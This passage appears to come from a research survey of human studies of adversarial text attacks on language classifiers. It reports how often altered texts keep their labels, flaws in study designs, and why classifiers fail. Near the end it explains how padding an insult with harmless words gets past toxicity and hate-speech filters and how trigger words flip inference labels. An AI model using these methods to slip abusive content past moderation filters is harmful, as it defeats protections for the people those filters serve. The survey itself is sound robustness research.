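This study tested only word substitution, on short English reviews. It did not test whole-sentence paraphrase or concatenation, and Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that readers may respond differently to insertions and deletions. These results therefore don't justify assigning SCPN a 72% validity rate or an added sentence a 60% suspicion rate.

Readers misjudged about one ordinary review in nine and suspected that about one in five had been altered, so a human test of paraphrase or concatenation that lacks unaltered texts for comparison will count some of the readers' normal errors as effects of the attack. A paraphrase can probably also change the label readers choose while still sounding natural, as BAE and CLARE did, because a fluent rewriter can drop or reverse a claim without leaving an odd word for the reader to notice.

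A reader who spots a sentence added by concatenation can ignore it and still give the right label. Readers may therefore suspect that the text was altered and still label it correctly, unlike when a word is substituted.

### One attack, three validity rates

Even for a single attack, validity depends on the texts and on the questions readers are asked. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave the original label to 86% of the texts altered by TextFooler. In two other studies, the figures were 69% and 93%.

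The lower figure comes from *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), which compared TextFooler with HotFlip, which uses the classifier's gradient to choose replacement words, and TYC, which shifts a word's embedding and substitutes a nearby word. All three attacked a classifier of Yelp reviews with at most 50 words. Crowdworkers judged 50 successful examples from each attack, plus 50 originals, and could answer "cannot tell" when asked about sentiment. The results below are for attacks strong enough to cut the classifier's accuracy from 97% to about 75%.

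| Attack | Same sentiment | Opposite | Cannot tell | Natural | Somewhat natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 6% | 7% | 72% | 22% |
| TextFooler | 69% | 21% | 10% | 74% | 15% |
| HotFlip | 57% | 27% | 15% | 48% | 40% |
| TYC | 33% | 33% | 34% | 28% | 38% |

TextFooler's texts seemed as natural as the originals, but readers assigned the opposite sentiment to a fifth of them. Workers also judged 74% of them to be good paraphrases, compared with very few of the texts from HotFlip or TYC.

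HotFlip did no better when Xu and colleagues limited it to changing one word. Only 44% of its successful attacks then kept the original sentiment, and 40% had the opposite one. With 50 texts, either figure could be off by about 14 points, so the difference from 57% may be chance. But a one-word attack would often be invalid because the word that most affects a sentiment classifier is likely to be the one that expresses the opinion. Xu and colleagues say that these attacks in a way "cheat" by reversing the sentiment.

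The higher figure for TextFooler comes from Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. They used full-length film reviews from IMDb. In the successful examples that kept their sentiment, TextFooler changed an average of 8% of the words. One review complained that famous actors had appeared in "one of the dullest movies" the writer had ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and the classifier labelled the review positive. Readers still gave it the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of the review made the writer's opinion obvious, whereas in a one-line review "neatest" would have read as praise.

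Length probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Three other attacks appear in both the IMDb study and the one by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and all three preserved the label more often on the longer IMDb texts: BAE in 82% of cases instead of 55%, PSO in 82% instead of 64%, and FGA in 86% instead of 84%. The scoring also contributed to the difference, because Mozes and colleagues averaged several ratings for each review and left out 80 texts whose average was exactly neutral, which removed some of the unclear cases.

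### Can people make better substitutions than programs?

Many of the failures described so far come from programs that choose words badly, so Mozes and colleagues asked whether people could do better under the same restrictions. They had 43 crowdworkers try to fool a RoBERTa classifier by replacing words in film reviews, without adding or deleting any. An interface coloured the words that most affected the classifier's prediction and showed the new prediction after every change.

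The workers succeeded on 86% of the reviews when they could ignore meaning and grammar, but on only 49% when they had to preserve both. Other people then rated the results for sentiment and naturalness.

| Attacker | Success rate | Label kept, successes | Label kept, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 90% |
| FGA | 38.2% | 86% | 98% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 97% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 100% (one text) |
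| PSO | 100% | 82% | No failures |

People had clear instructions to preserve the sentiment, but they did so in only 58% of their successful attacks, much less often than the programs. In their failed attacks, where the classifier kept its label, 90% of readers' verdicts matched the original label. Averaging verdicts over successful and failed attacks therefore makes the successful ones look more valid than they are.

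The test may have been unfair to people because the interface drew their attention to the words that carry the sentiment, which matter most to a sentiment classifier. Some workers may also have given up on preserving the meaning because the work took so long. Mozes and colleagues estimated that the whole job would take less than an hour, but the final task alone took nearly two hours on average.

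Among the successful examples that kept their sentiment, the human versions did not differ significantly in naturalness from any program's. On a five-point scale, the human versions scored 0.50 lower than the originals, TextFooler's 0.67 lower and BAE's 0.20 lower. Few texts remained at this stage, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. People needed far fewer queries to the classifier, about 11 for each of these examples, not counting those used to colour the words, compared with about 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for PSO.

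### Suspicion as a matter of degree

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) asked crowdworkers to rate texts from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it, with no alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). This scale measures how sure the reader is, which a yes-or-no question does not. The study used film reviews of about 21 words and four attacks. One attack, by Pruthi and colleagues, introduces typos, and the other three replace words. Alzantot's attack is closely related to FGA.

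| Text | Average suspicion | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 76% | 17% |
| Alzantot | 2.23 | 71% | 21% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 69% | 21% |
| Pruthi (typos) | 2.55 | 60% | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 55% | 35% |

Readers thought that most of the altered texts were probably human. Across all four attacks, they rated only 27% as probably or definitely altered, compared with 60% in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Tonni and colleagues suggest that the two results are closer than they look, since the figure rises to 71% if every rating except 1 counts as suspicion. But by that standard readers also suspected 61% of the originals, compared with 21% in the earlier study. The gap between altered and original texts is about 10 points by either standard, while Dyrmishi and colleagues found a gap of 39.

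The two studies' results therefore still conflict. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across the range of alteration, up to 40% of the words, so they included many heavily altered ones. They also told participants that the program replaced words, which gave readers something to look for. Tonni and colleagues told participants only that an algorithm had changed some of the texts, in characters, words or other ways. Readers also found BAE's texts less suspicious than TextFooler's in the earlier study but more suspicious in the later one, and Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why.

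Individual readers also disagreed with one another. Three crowdsourcing workers rated each of 315 texts, and all three gave the same rating to only 43. In a smaller test, three native English speakers from outside the crowdsourcing site disagreed about as much, so carelessness among the workers probably does not fully explain the disagreement.

Tonni and colleagues also told a separate group, truthfully, that most of the texts were altered. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, but average suspicion rose by 0.37 for original texts and only 0.22 for altered ones. The warning seems to have made readers more suspicious in general without helping them distinguish altered texts from originals, although this test had only 151 ratings of originals.

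The ratings barely correlated with standard automatic measures of similarity between the altered text and its original (the strongest correlation was −0.14). A similarity threshold, the usual safeguard in these attacks, therefore does very little to keep a text from looking suspicious.

Tonni and colleagues trained a program to predict readers' ratings directly. Its predictions correlated moderately with the actual ratings (0.52). They then made TextFooler reject any text with a predicted rating above 2.5, and asked readers to compare 23 of its more suspicious earlier texts with the new versions. In 18 of the 23 pairs, readers more often took the new version for the human-written one. The researchers did not check whether the new versions kept their original labels.

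### How close is the altered text to the original?

In a follow-up, *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed people TextFooler's versions beside the originals, with the changed words highlighted. They rated each pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average was 2.94 for film reviews and 2.82 for Trustpilot customer reviews. Readers rated 17% of the film reviews and 10% of the Trustpilot reviews as very close.

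Readers found TextFooler's altered film reviews hardly more suspicious than the originals when they read them alone, but moderately different when they could compare the two. Someone who sees only the altered version can therefore miss a change in meaning.

Changed names stood out most. For example, a customer wrote about importing cables "from the us and china", and TextFooler changed "china" to "porcelain". Trustpilot texts with a changed name averaged 3.12. Wrong word forms and foreign words had no significant effect, though only 22 texts contained a foreign word. Together, the three kinds of change explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings, so avoiding them can't solve most of the problem.

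Tonni and colleagues nevertheless tried adding rules against all three. They applied the rules to the 449 Trustpilot texts with the worst ratings, and 247 of the new versions were rated better. A second rating of the unchanged texts would probably also have been better on average, because most of the original ratings came from one person and readers often disagreed. The overall average improved from 2.82 to 2.54, but an improvement was guaranteed because Tonni and colleagues used the new version only where it had scored better.

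### Which attacks have been tested on readers?

The table lists the main results from human readers for each type of attack. Figures in brackets are for unaltered text in the same study. "Not tested" means readers in that study were not asked about that property.

| Attack type | Study | Readers tested | Label kept | Judged natural | Coherence measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic paraphrase (sentiment) | Iyyer and colleagues | 3 per text | 77% | Not tested | Not tested |
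| Paraphrase trained against a classifier | Roth and colleagues | 3 researchers | 59% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Language-model rewriting of spam and abuse | Sultana and colleagues | None | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Added sentence, question answering (AddOneSent) | Jia and Liang | 3 per question | F1 89.2 (92.6) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Added sentence, reviews | T3 | 505 over two tasks | 82% (95%) | Not tested | Not tested |
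| Added tautology | Naik and colleagues | 3 | 91% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Natural-looking trigger | Song and colleagues | 5 per text | Not tested | 44% (83%) | Not tested |
| Harmless words added to hateful posts | Gröndahl and colleagues | None | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Nine word-substitution attacks | Dyrmishi and colleagues | 378 | 72% (89%) | 40% (79%) | Clarity only, 2.60 (3.44) |
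| TextFooler, short reviews | Xu and colleagues | Crowdworkers, number not given | 69% (86%) | 74% (72%) | Not tested |
| Four word-substitution attacks, long reviews | Mozes and colleagues | 120 for each question | 82% to 93% | Ratings only | Not tested |
| Typos and word substitution | Tonni and colleagues | Crowdworkers, 1 or 3 per text | Not tested | 64% (76%) | Not tested |

Only the word-substitution studies asked readers both what label the text should have and whether it seemed natural. Readers gave only the label or answer for syntactic paraphrase and added sentences, and judged only naturalness for triggers.

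None of these studies directly measured whether the parts of a text fit together. The closest measure is clarity, a poor substitute when testing concatenation because an unrelated sentence can still be clear.

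## What can distort the results of a human study?

TextFooler is a word-substitution attack whose validity ranged from 69% to 93% across studies. Two teams asked readers different questions about its output and got different results. The team that developed it reported that readers found the output very similar to the original text. A year later, another team found that readers were on average unsure whether the output kept the original meaning.

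### The wording of the question

In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019), two judges compared 100 altered film-review sentences with their originals. They rated each pair similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 for the film reviews and 0.86 for 100 inference examples.

Morris and colleagues asked ten crowdworkers per text whether the changes preserved the meaning. They used a scale from 1 to 5, with 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 over three sets of reviews, and Alzantot's GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. On film-review sentences alone, TextFooler scored 3.37, or 0.59 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

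The wording of the question put to raters matters. In one example, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. A rater could defend calling the two sentences "similar", but could hardly say that the new one "preserves the meaning".

The studies differed in more than the wording of their questions. Jin and colleagues' film-review examples had fooled an LSTM, while Morris and colleagues attacked BERT, which takes slightly more changes to fool, and highlighted the changes. Neither team put both questions to the same readers about the same texts, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from wording alone. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) offers a hint, since its volunteers gave altered news texts a similarity of 0.86 out of 1, but their labels matched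 the original ones only 77% of the time.

Morris and colleagues then adjusted TextFooler's automatic limits to match human judgment. They had people rate replacements with different similarity scores, and the average answer reached "agree" at a similarity of about 0.9 for single words and 0.98 for whole passages. They rebuilt the attack with those limits and a grammar checker.

| Texts | Meaning, before | Meaning, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
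|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |

Most of TextFooler's success evidently depended on replacements that the stricter limits exclude. But 10.6% is not the share of valid attacks. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) object in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that these limits also exclude replacements that readers would accept.

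Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, kept TextFooler's usual limits and had five annotators judge 100 of its successful attacks on each dataset. Counting only the attacks judged acceptable lowered the success rate from 96.4% to 41.5% on film-review sentences and from 90.5% to 7.2% on Yelp reviews. The researchers asked only whether the original and altered texts had a "similar meaning", so a stricter question might have lowered both figures further.

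### Readers who mislabel untouched text

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) changed individual characters in news texts and asked crowdworkers to identify the topic. Median accuracy was 87.49% on untouched texts and 85.71% on altered ones, so the attack lowered it by less than two percentage points. Without the result for untouched texts, a reader could wrongly attribute the whole error rate on altered texts, about one in seven, to the attack.

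The same correction matters for the nine word-substitution attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested. Readers gave the original label to 88.8% of the untouched reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones, so the attacks account for 16.9 points of the 28.1% error rate on altered reviews.

Those 16.9 points count extra mistakes, not spoiled texts. To estimate the number of spoiled texts, let s be the share of altered reviews that still deserve their original label, and assume that readers label these as well as untouched ones. Let g be the chance that a reader gives a spoiled text its original label anyway. Then

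0.719 = 0.888s + g(1 − s), so s = (0.719 − g) / (0.888 − g)

| What readers do with a spoiled text | g | Share of texts spoiled (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the opposite label | 0 | 19% |
| Choose the opposite label, with their usual error rate | 0.112 | 22% |
| Guess | 0.5 | 44% |

The raw 28% overstates the damage if the attacks mostly reverse a review's meaning. It understates the damage if they mostly produce gibberish, because a reader who guesses is right half the time. Xu and colleagues gave their readers a "cannot tell" option, which helps separate the two cases.

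### The worst of several versions

AddSent's distracting sentences lowered readers' F1 from 92.6 to 79.5, but each question's score was the worst from up to five versions of the paragraph. Jia and Liang point out that readers would do worse under this rule even if every version were the original, because a mistake by any one group of readers could lower the score.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. On the original paragraphs, readers fell 7.4 points short of a perfect 100. If each reading carries a 7.4% chance of a wrong answer, the chance of at least one wrong answer in five is

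1 − 0.926^5 ≈ 0.32

Repetition alone could therefore leave readers 32 points short of perfect, which is more than the 20.5 points they actually fell short under AddSent.

The calculation treats every lost point as part of a completely wrong answer, although F1 gives partial credit. It also assumes five versions of every question, but some questions had fewer than five approved sentences or none. Finally, it assumes that the five readings are independent. A confusing question will mislead one group after another, so repeated readings add fewer new errors than the formula implies, and they would add none if every group got the same questions wrong. Three independent readings would give a shortfall of 21 points, almost exactly what Jia and Liang observed.

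AddSent's human score could therefore occur even if the added sentences had no effect on readers, but it doesn't prove that they had none. The 3.4-point loss under AddOneSent is better evidence of their effect. The worst-case rule also makes the comparison with models unfair, because a model normally gives the same answer each time it reads the same paragraph and so has no random errors to accumulate. A fair control would show the original paragraph to the same number of groups and keep the worst answer.

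### What the reader has in view

Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether replacing one word with another preserves the meaning. Some workers saw only the two words, while others saw them highlighted in a short fragment of the text.

| Attack | Words alone | Words in a fragment | Accepted in a fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
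| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS is as good as TextFooler when judged on word pairs alone, but clearly worse in context, because it takes synonyms from a dictionary without checking which sense of the word the writer meant. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example "I highly recommend it", where the dictionary offers "urge" as a synonym for "recommend". They examined 26,600 of PWWS's replacements in news texts and found that only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense. A program identified the senses, so these figures contain some error, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

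Showing participants only a fragment of a text can also distort the results. In the long film review that TextFooler altered, someone who saw only the words around "neatest" might have called the attack invalid, although readers of the whole review were not misled.

From their fragments, Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. They count an attack as preserving meaning only if every replacement in the text passes. If 24% of replacements pass and an attack makes three, the chance that all three pass is 0.24^3, or 1.4%. This calculation assumes that replacements are independent. They argue that the result, if anything, overstates how often attacks preserve meaning, partly because readers become less tolerant as changes accumulate.

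An estimate of how many texts pass, based on ratings of individual replacements, could also be too low if good replacements cluster in the same texts. The true share could be as high as 24% in the extreme case where each text has only good replacements or only bad ones. Herel and colleagues avoided this problem by having annotators judge whole texts. The annotators accepted about 43% of TextFooler's successful attacks on film-review sentences but only 8% of those on Yelp reviews.

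Results also depend on whether readers see the original. Readers can't notice that a claim has disappeared if they see only the altered text. In Morris and colleagues' study, workers who saw single sentences judged 43% of TextFooler's sentences to be real, compared with 81% of the originals. Showing readers both versions lets them catch lost claims, but they may also object to changes that no victim would notice. If readers see a summary instead of the original, as in the lie-detection experiment, they can't check any detail the summary leaves out.

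### Majority votes and averages

A study that reports only the majority vote of its readers can understate how much an attack affects each reader. Suppose five readers each label 90% of untouched texts correctly, and an attack lowers each reader's accuracy to 80%. If the readers err independently, the majority's accuracy falls from about 99% to 94%, a loss of five points when individual readers lost ten.

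In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) took the majority vote of five readers. Accuracy fell only from 92% to 90% on long film reviews, but from 90% to 81% on news texts. Part of this difference may come from the voting rule. With two possible labels, five votes always produce a majority, however confused the readers are. The news task has four labels, so votes can split two, two and one, and they counted a text without a majority as an error. They did not publish the individual votes, so readers of the paper cannot tell how many film reviews were labelled correctly by only three votes to two.

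Averages can hide disagreement in the same way. In the part of Morris and colleagues' study where TextFooler averaged 3.28, only about five of the ten workers, on average, chose the most common of the five answers for a text. If they had clicked at random, nearly four would have chosen the same answer. Some of the middling scores must therefore combine ratings from people who thought the meaning had survived and people who thought it had not, rather than reflect shared uncertainty.

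### Texts chosen by an automatic score

Readers in a human study usually see only the rewrites that passed an automatic similarity filter. Herel and colleagues show that such a filter can be poor. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, slightly higher than the 0.89 it gives when "tasty" replaces "good". The encoder learned largely from context, so it fails to distinguish opposites, much as BAE and CLARE do.

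Hauser and colleagues found that readers accepted more replacements as similarity scores rose. But readers accepted only 3% of the replacements made by BAE, which requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936.

With a weak filter, a human study measures the filter as much as the attack. Herel and colleagues kept TextFooler's search and replaced the encoder with one trained on labelled text, which scores the "good" and "bad" sentences at 0.63. The share of successful attacks that annotators accepted rose from 43% to 69% on film-review sentences and from 8% to 42% on Yelp reviews. (Some of the gain on Yelp may be special to that site, because Yelp reviews were among the new encoder's training data.)

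Different filters can also make one attack look stronger than another. TextFooler had reported higher success rates than GeneticAttack, but it accepted less similar replacement words. When Morris and colleagues gave both the same limits, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones), though it needed at least 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

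### Paid readers who skim

To test their crowdworkers, Meng and Wattenhofer showed them pairs of identical texts as well as altered texts. They asked how similar the two identical texts were on a scale from 1 to 5, where the only correct answer was 5.

| Texts | Identical pair | Original and altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 4.13 | 3.40 | 0.73 |
| Short news texts | 4.96 | 3.29 | 1.67 |

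Without the identical pairs, the attack seems to have damaged film reviews and news about equally, but with them, the damage to news is more than twice the damage to reviews. Meng and Wattenhofer think long reviews made it hard for workers to tell whether two texts were identical, though some workers may not have tried.

Workers paid per judgment have little reason to read long texts in full. Morris and colleagues paid six cents for each judgment of meaning, so a worker who wanted to earn $12 an hour would have 18 seconds per pair. The long film reviews average over 200 words, which take most people more than half a minute to read once. Highlighting the changes makes the job feasible, but it also makes it easy for workers to judge the highlighted words and skip the context. The study had no questions with known answers to catch careless workers, and Morris and colleagues recommend adding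 some in future.

Workers who click at random raise the raw error rate but shrink the accuracy gap between altered and untouched texts. Suppose attentive readers would label 95% of untouched reviews and 75% of altered ones correctly. If a fifth of the workers instead guess between two labels, those figures become 86% and 70%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 16.

Recruiting specialists avoids some of this but changes who the result applies to. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) recruited 31 master's and doctoral students with a background in the field for several tests, including one of whether people notice altered text in scientific papers. The students resemble the people who read such papers, but they may notice things that readers of film reviews or scam emails would miss.

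### Labels that survive a change of meaning

Herel and colleagues' annotators thought that only 8% of TextFooler's successful attacks on Yelp reviews kept the original meaning. In Mozes and colleagues' study of long film reviews, 93% of TextFooler's successful attacks kept the original label. The studies used different datasets and classifiers, but their results need not conflict, because a review can lose much of its content and keep its sentiment.

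Coarser labels hide more changes in meaning. News classifiers often choose between only four topics, such as sports and business, so a rewrite could change who won a match and still count as valid. Inference labels are more sensitive. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise describes a running kid in a red hat. If an attack changes the hypothesis from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running", the correct label changes from entailment to neutral. The same swap would rarely change the label of a film review.

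*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes a six-level scale that separates these kinds of damage. It has one level for sentences with the same topic but a different meaning and another for sentences with essentially the same meaning but some unnatural expressions, two cases that a topic label can't distinguish.

### A study that could settle the question

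*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) notes that research on how people perceive adversarial text is still limited, and that most evaluations count an attack as successful if the model makes an error. To test whether an attack leaves human readers unaffected, a study would start with a random sample of the texts that fooled the classifier. The researchers would report which filters those texts had passed and would not clean up the sample by hand.

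Each reader would see only one version of a text, either the original or the altered one, chosen at random. Readers would first give a label, with "cannot tell" as an option, and then say whether anything seemed odd, since asking about oddness first could make them suspicious. A separate group would compare each altered text with its full original and say whether the meaning had survived. To check how carefully this group was reading, the researchers would include some pairs of identical texts and some with obviously opposite meanings. They would publish every judgment along with the averages.

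Researchers would also decide in advance how large a drop in readers' accuracy to treat as negligible. For four of the nine attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested, readers' labels were not significantly less accurate than for untouched texts, but either the attacks did no harm or the sample was too small to reveal the harm. Many of the studies described so far used about 100 texts of each kind. With one judgment per text and the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 210 texts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 89% to 79%, and about 730 to detect a fall from 89% to 84%.

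Studies of paraphrase and concatenation attacks each need one more comparison. For a paraphrase attack, some readers should see ordinary paraphrases that weren't selected to fool a classifier, because any rewriting loses a little meaning. For a concatenation attack, some readers should see the original with a harmless sentence of the same length added in the same place. If these readers make as many mistakes as readers of the attacked text, the mistakes come from the extra length or the interruption rather than from what the attacker's sentence says.

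## Why do classifiers react to changes that readers discount?

A toy toxicity filter is enough to show how harmless words can hide an insult. The filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights, and labels a comment abusive if the total is above 1. These weights are only for illustration:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| idiot | +3.0 |
| you | +0.2 |
| are, an | 0 |
| garden | −0.7 |
| thanks | −0.8 |
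| lovely | −0.9 |

"You are an idiot" scores 3.2, so the filter catches it. "You are an idiot thanks lovely garden" scores 0.8 and gets through, because the negative weights of the three harmless words offset much of the positive weight of "idiot". These negative weights make sense for ordinary comments, since people who write about gardens are seldom abusing anyone. The word "garden" is therefore a sign that a comment is harmless, unless an attacker added it on purpose.

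Now suppose the filter averages the weights and labels a comment abusive if the average is above 0.25. The insult alone averages 0.8 (3.2 divided by 4 words). Nine more words with a weight of zero bring the average down to 0.246 (3.2 divided by 13), and the comment passes. Enough neutral padding can therefore defeat this filter. The first filter adds the weights, so the same nine words would not change its total, and only words with negative weights can defeat it.

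A third filter could use only the highest weight in the comment. That would be 3.0 for this insult, however many words the attacker added. But the filter would also block "I was an idiot to doubt you".

### An insult among harmless words

People judge abuse in roughly the third way, since an insult is still an insult when "thanks, lovely garden" follows it. Gröndahl and colleagues mean this when they say that hatefulness depends on whether hateful content is present, not on how much of the text it makes up. But a review with ten compliments and one complaint is still favourable, so adding or averaging suits sentiment much better than toxicity.

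Harmless words can make a comment acceptable if they change how the writer uses the hostile ones. For example, "'You are an idiot' is what he told me, and I reported him" is a complaint about abuse. A reader can tell this from the grammar, which none of the three toy filters use.

Real detectors also make the third filter's mistake. When Gröndahl and colleagues inserted a swear word into "You are great", the toxicity score from Google's Perspective rose from 0.03 to 0.82. They also tested five hate-speech classifiers on tweets that were offensive but not hateful. Four got only 23% to 40% of these tweets right. The fifth got 89% right, but largely by luck, because it had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of harmless text and more than 40% of the words in an average tweet were unknown to it.

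If padding works because classifiers associate harmless words with harmless posts, then training them on hateful posts that contain the same words should weaken that association and, with it, the attack. Retraining did weaken the attack on most of the classifiers. One, trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims, had an F1 of 0.69 before the attack, 0.18 with common words added, and 0.70 after retraining.

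Another classifier recovered less. Adding words from harmless posts lowered its F1 from 0.43 to 0.01, and retraining raised it only to 0.27. Only about 5% of its training posts were hateful, so Gröndahl and colleagues expected the added words to remain associated with the non-hateful label. The result fits this explanation, but they did not test it by retraining on a balanced set.

### Words that predict a label

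Neural classifiers can also learn associations between words and labels, although they do not store a single weight for each word. Natural language inference datasets contain many such associations because of how the examples are written. A crowdworker reads a premise and writes a hypothesis that the premise entails, contradicts or leaves open. An easy way to contradict a sentence about people is to write that nobody is there, which probably explains why "nobody" is strongly associated with contradiction.

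Wallace and colleagues measured these associations with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which can be written as

PMI = log(P(label | word) / P(label))

A word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with a label is zero when the two are not associated. If a third of all examples are contradictions but 90% of the hypotheses containing a certain word are, that word's PMI with contradiction is log(0.9 / 0.333), or about 1. Most of the universal triggers found for the SNLI dataset had high PMI with the label the attacker wanted, and "nobody" ranked highest.

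They then skipped the search and put high-PMI words in front of hypotheses that the premise entailed. Adding "no" lowered one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 2.3%, while "tv" lowered it to 1.5% and "naked" to 3.8%. "No" may change what the hypothesis means, but "tv" hardly turns an entailed sentence into a contradiction, so it is better evidence that the association alone can cause the error. A more complete test would be to remove the association from the training data and check whether the triggers stopped working.

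Word associations explain much less in question answering. Wallace and colleagues built triggers containing a fixed wrong answer, such as "new york" for every "where" question. Some of the surrounding words made sense as associations, such as "because", which had the highest PMI of any word just before the answer to a "why" question. But others never appeared near such answers in the training data, and triggers made from high-PMI words worked only slightly better than adding the wrong answer alone.

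Wallace and colleagues got a clearer result from a different test, in which they cut each question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". The model gave the trigger's answer for every "who", "when" and "where" question and 96% of "why" questions, compared with 32% to 48% for the full questions. It apparently selected answers by type, such as a date for "when". Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" left the attack about as strong, which fits this explanation.

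### Assuming that shared words mean entailment

A model can also learn from the same datasets to rely on the number of words that two sentences share. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) examined the MultiNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in the other 261. A model that always answered "entailment" for such pairs would be right 89% of the time. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise, so the model could get those right by also checking for negation, and still ignore sentence structure.

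McCoy and colleagues wrote a test set, HANS, in which this shortcut is right for half the sentence pairs and wrong for the other half. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Four models trained on MultiNLI were nearly always right when the shortcut worked, but in most cases they were right less than 10% of the time when it failed. BERT was wrong on every pair that only swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

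These models fail to respond to a change in meaning, whereas paraphrase attacks usually exploit a model's response to changes that preserve meaning. But a model that relies on shared words should also react to harmless changes that reduce the overlap. Adding "and true is true" to a hypothesis reduces it, and this made BERT label many entailments neutral. RoBERTa mostly made the opposite error on the same test, so overlap can't be the whole explanation.

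McCoy and colleagues tested the role of the training data by adding 30,000 pairs like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of the original training set. Most of the models then did very well on HANS. The main exception was a model that ignores word order and so cannot tell some of the pairs apart. When the researchers left certain sentence types out of the added data, BERT still handled some of them well. But it got every pair wrong in which a passive premise entailed the hypothesis, probably because all the passives in the added data were non-entailments.

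Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, asked whether BERT lacked the necessary grammatical information or had it but did not use it. If BERT already had it, a few examples of one construction should improve its handling of others. They swapped the subject and object in hypotheses from MultiNLI. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the second sentence as not entailed by the first.

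Adding 1,215 of these pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on HANS pairs that share all their words but are not entailments, and did not change its accuracy on MultiNLI. BERT also improved on constructions that the new pairs did not contain, such as relative clauses (33% to 83%). Adding pairs with their words in random order did not help, so the benefit came from the grammar, not from the extra training data. However, BERT became less accurate on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer.

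Passives were an exception. BERT reached only 13% on them after training on the swapped pairs, and 1% when Min and colleagues trained it on passives instead. They conclude that BERT had useful knowledge of some constructions but perhaps not of passives.

### Sentence forms missing from the training data

Iyyer and colleagues attributed the success of their paraphrase attack to a lack of syntactic variety in the training data. Their retraining experiment supports this, but only for the templates used in the attack.

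Huang and Chang provide a somewhat better test, because they retrained their classifiers with four SynPG paraphrases of each sentence and then attacked with a different program, SCPN. Huang and colleagues found that paraphrases from their newer program gave more protection than SynPG's, and they credit the paraphrases' better quality. Varying the form of sentences may therefore not be enough if the new sentences no longer match their labels. Neither study tested adding an equal number of sentences in familiar forms, so some of the improvement could come from having more training data.

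*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a large language model can learn to associate a sentence form with a topic. The researchers trained OLMo-2, an open language model, on facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sentence form. Facts about countries, for example, followed the pattern "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The table gives the share of facts that the 7-billion-parameter version completed correctly after training.

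| Sentence given to the model | Form used for this kind of fact | Form used for another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | 92% | 51% |
| Synonyms in the same form | 91% | 43% |
| Antonyms in the same form | 90% | 49% |
| Random words in the same form | 22% | 27% |
| Paraphrase in a different form | 75% | 63% |

Replacing words with antonyms made almost no difference to accuracy when the form stayed the same, but using a form from another topic cut accuracy nearly in half. The model still needed some recognisable wording, because it did badly with random words. A larger version, with 13 billion parameters, was no more robust, and its accuracy on the exact wording fell from 94% to 40%.

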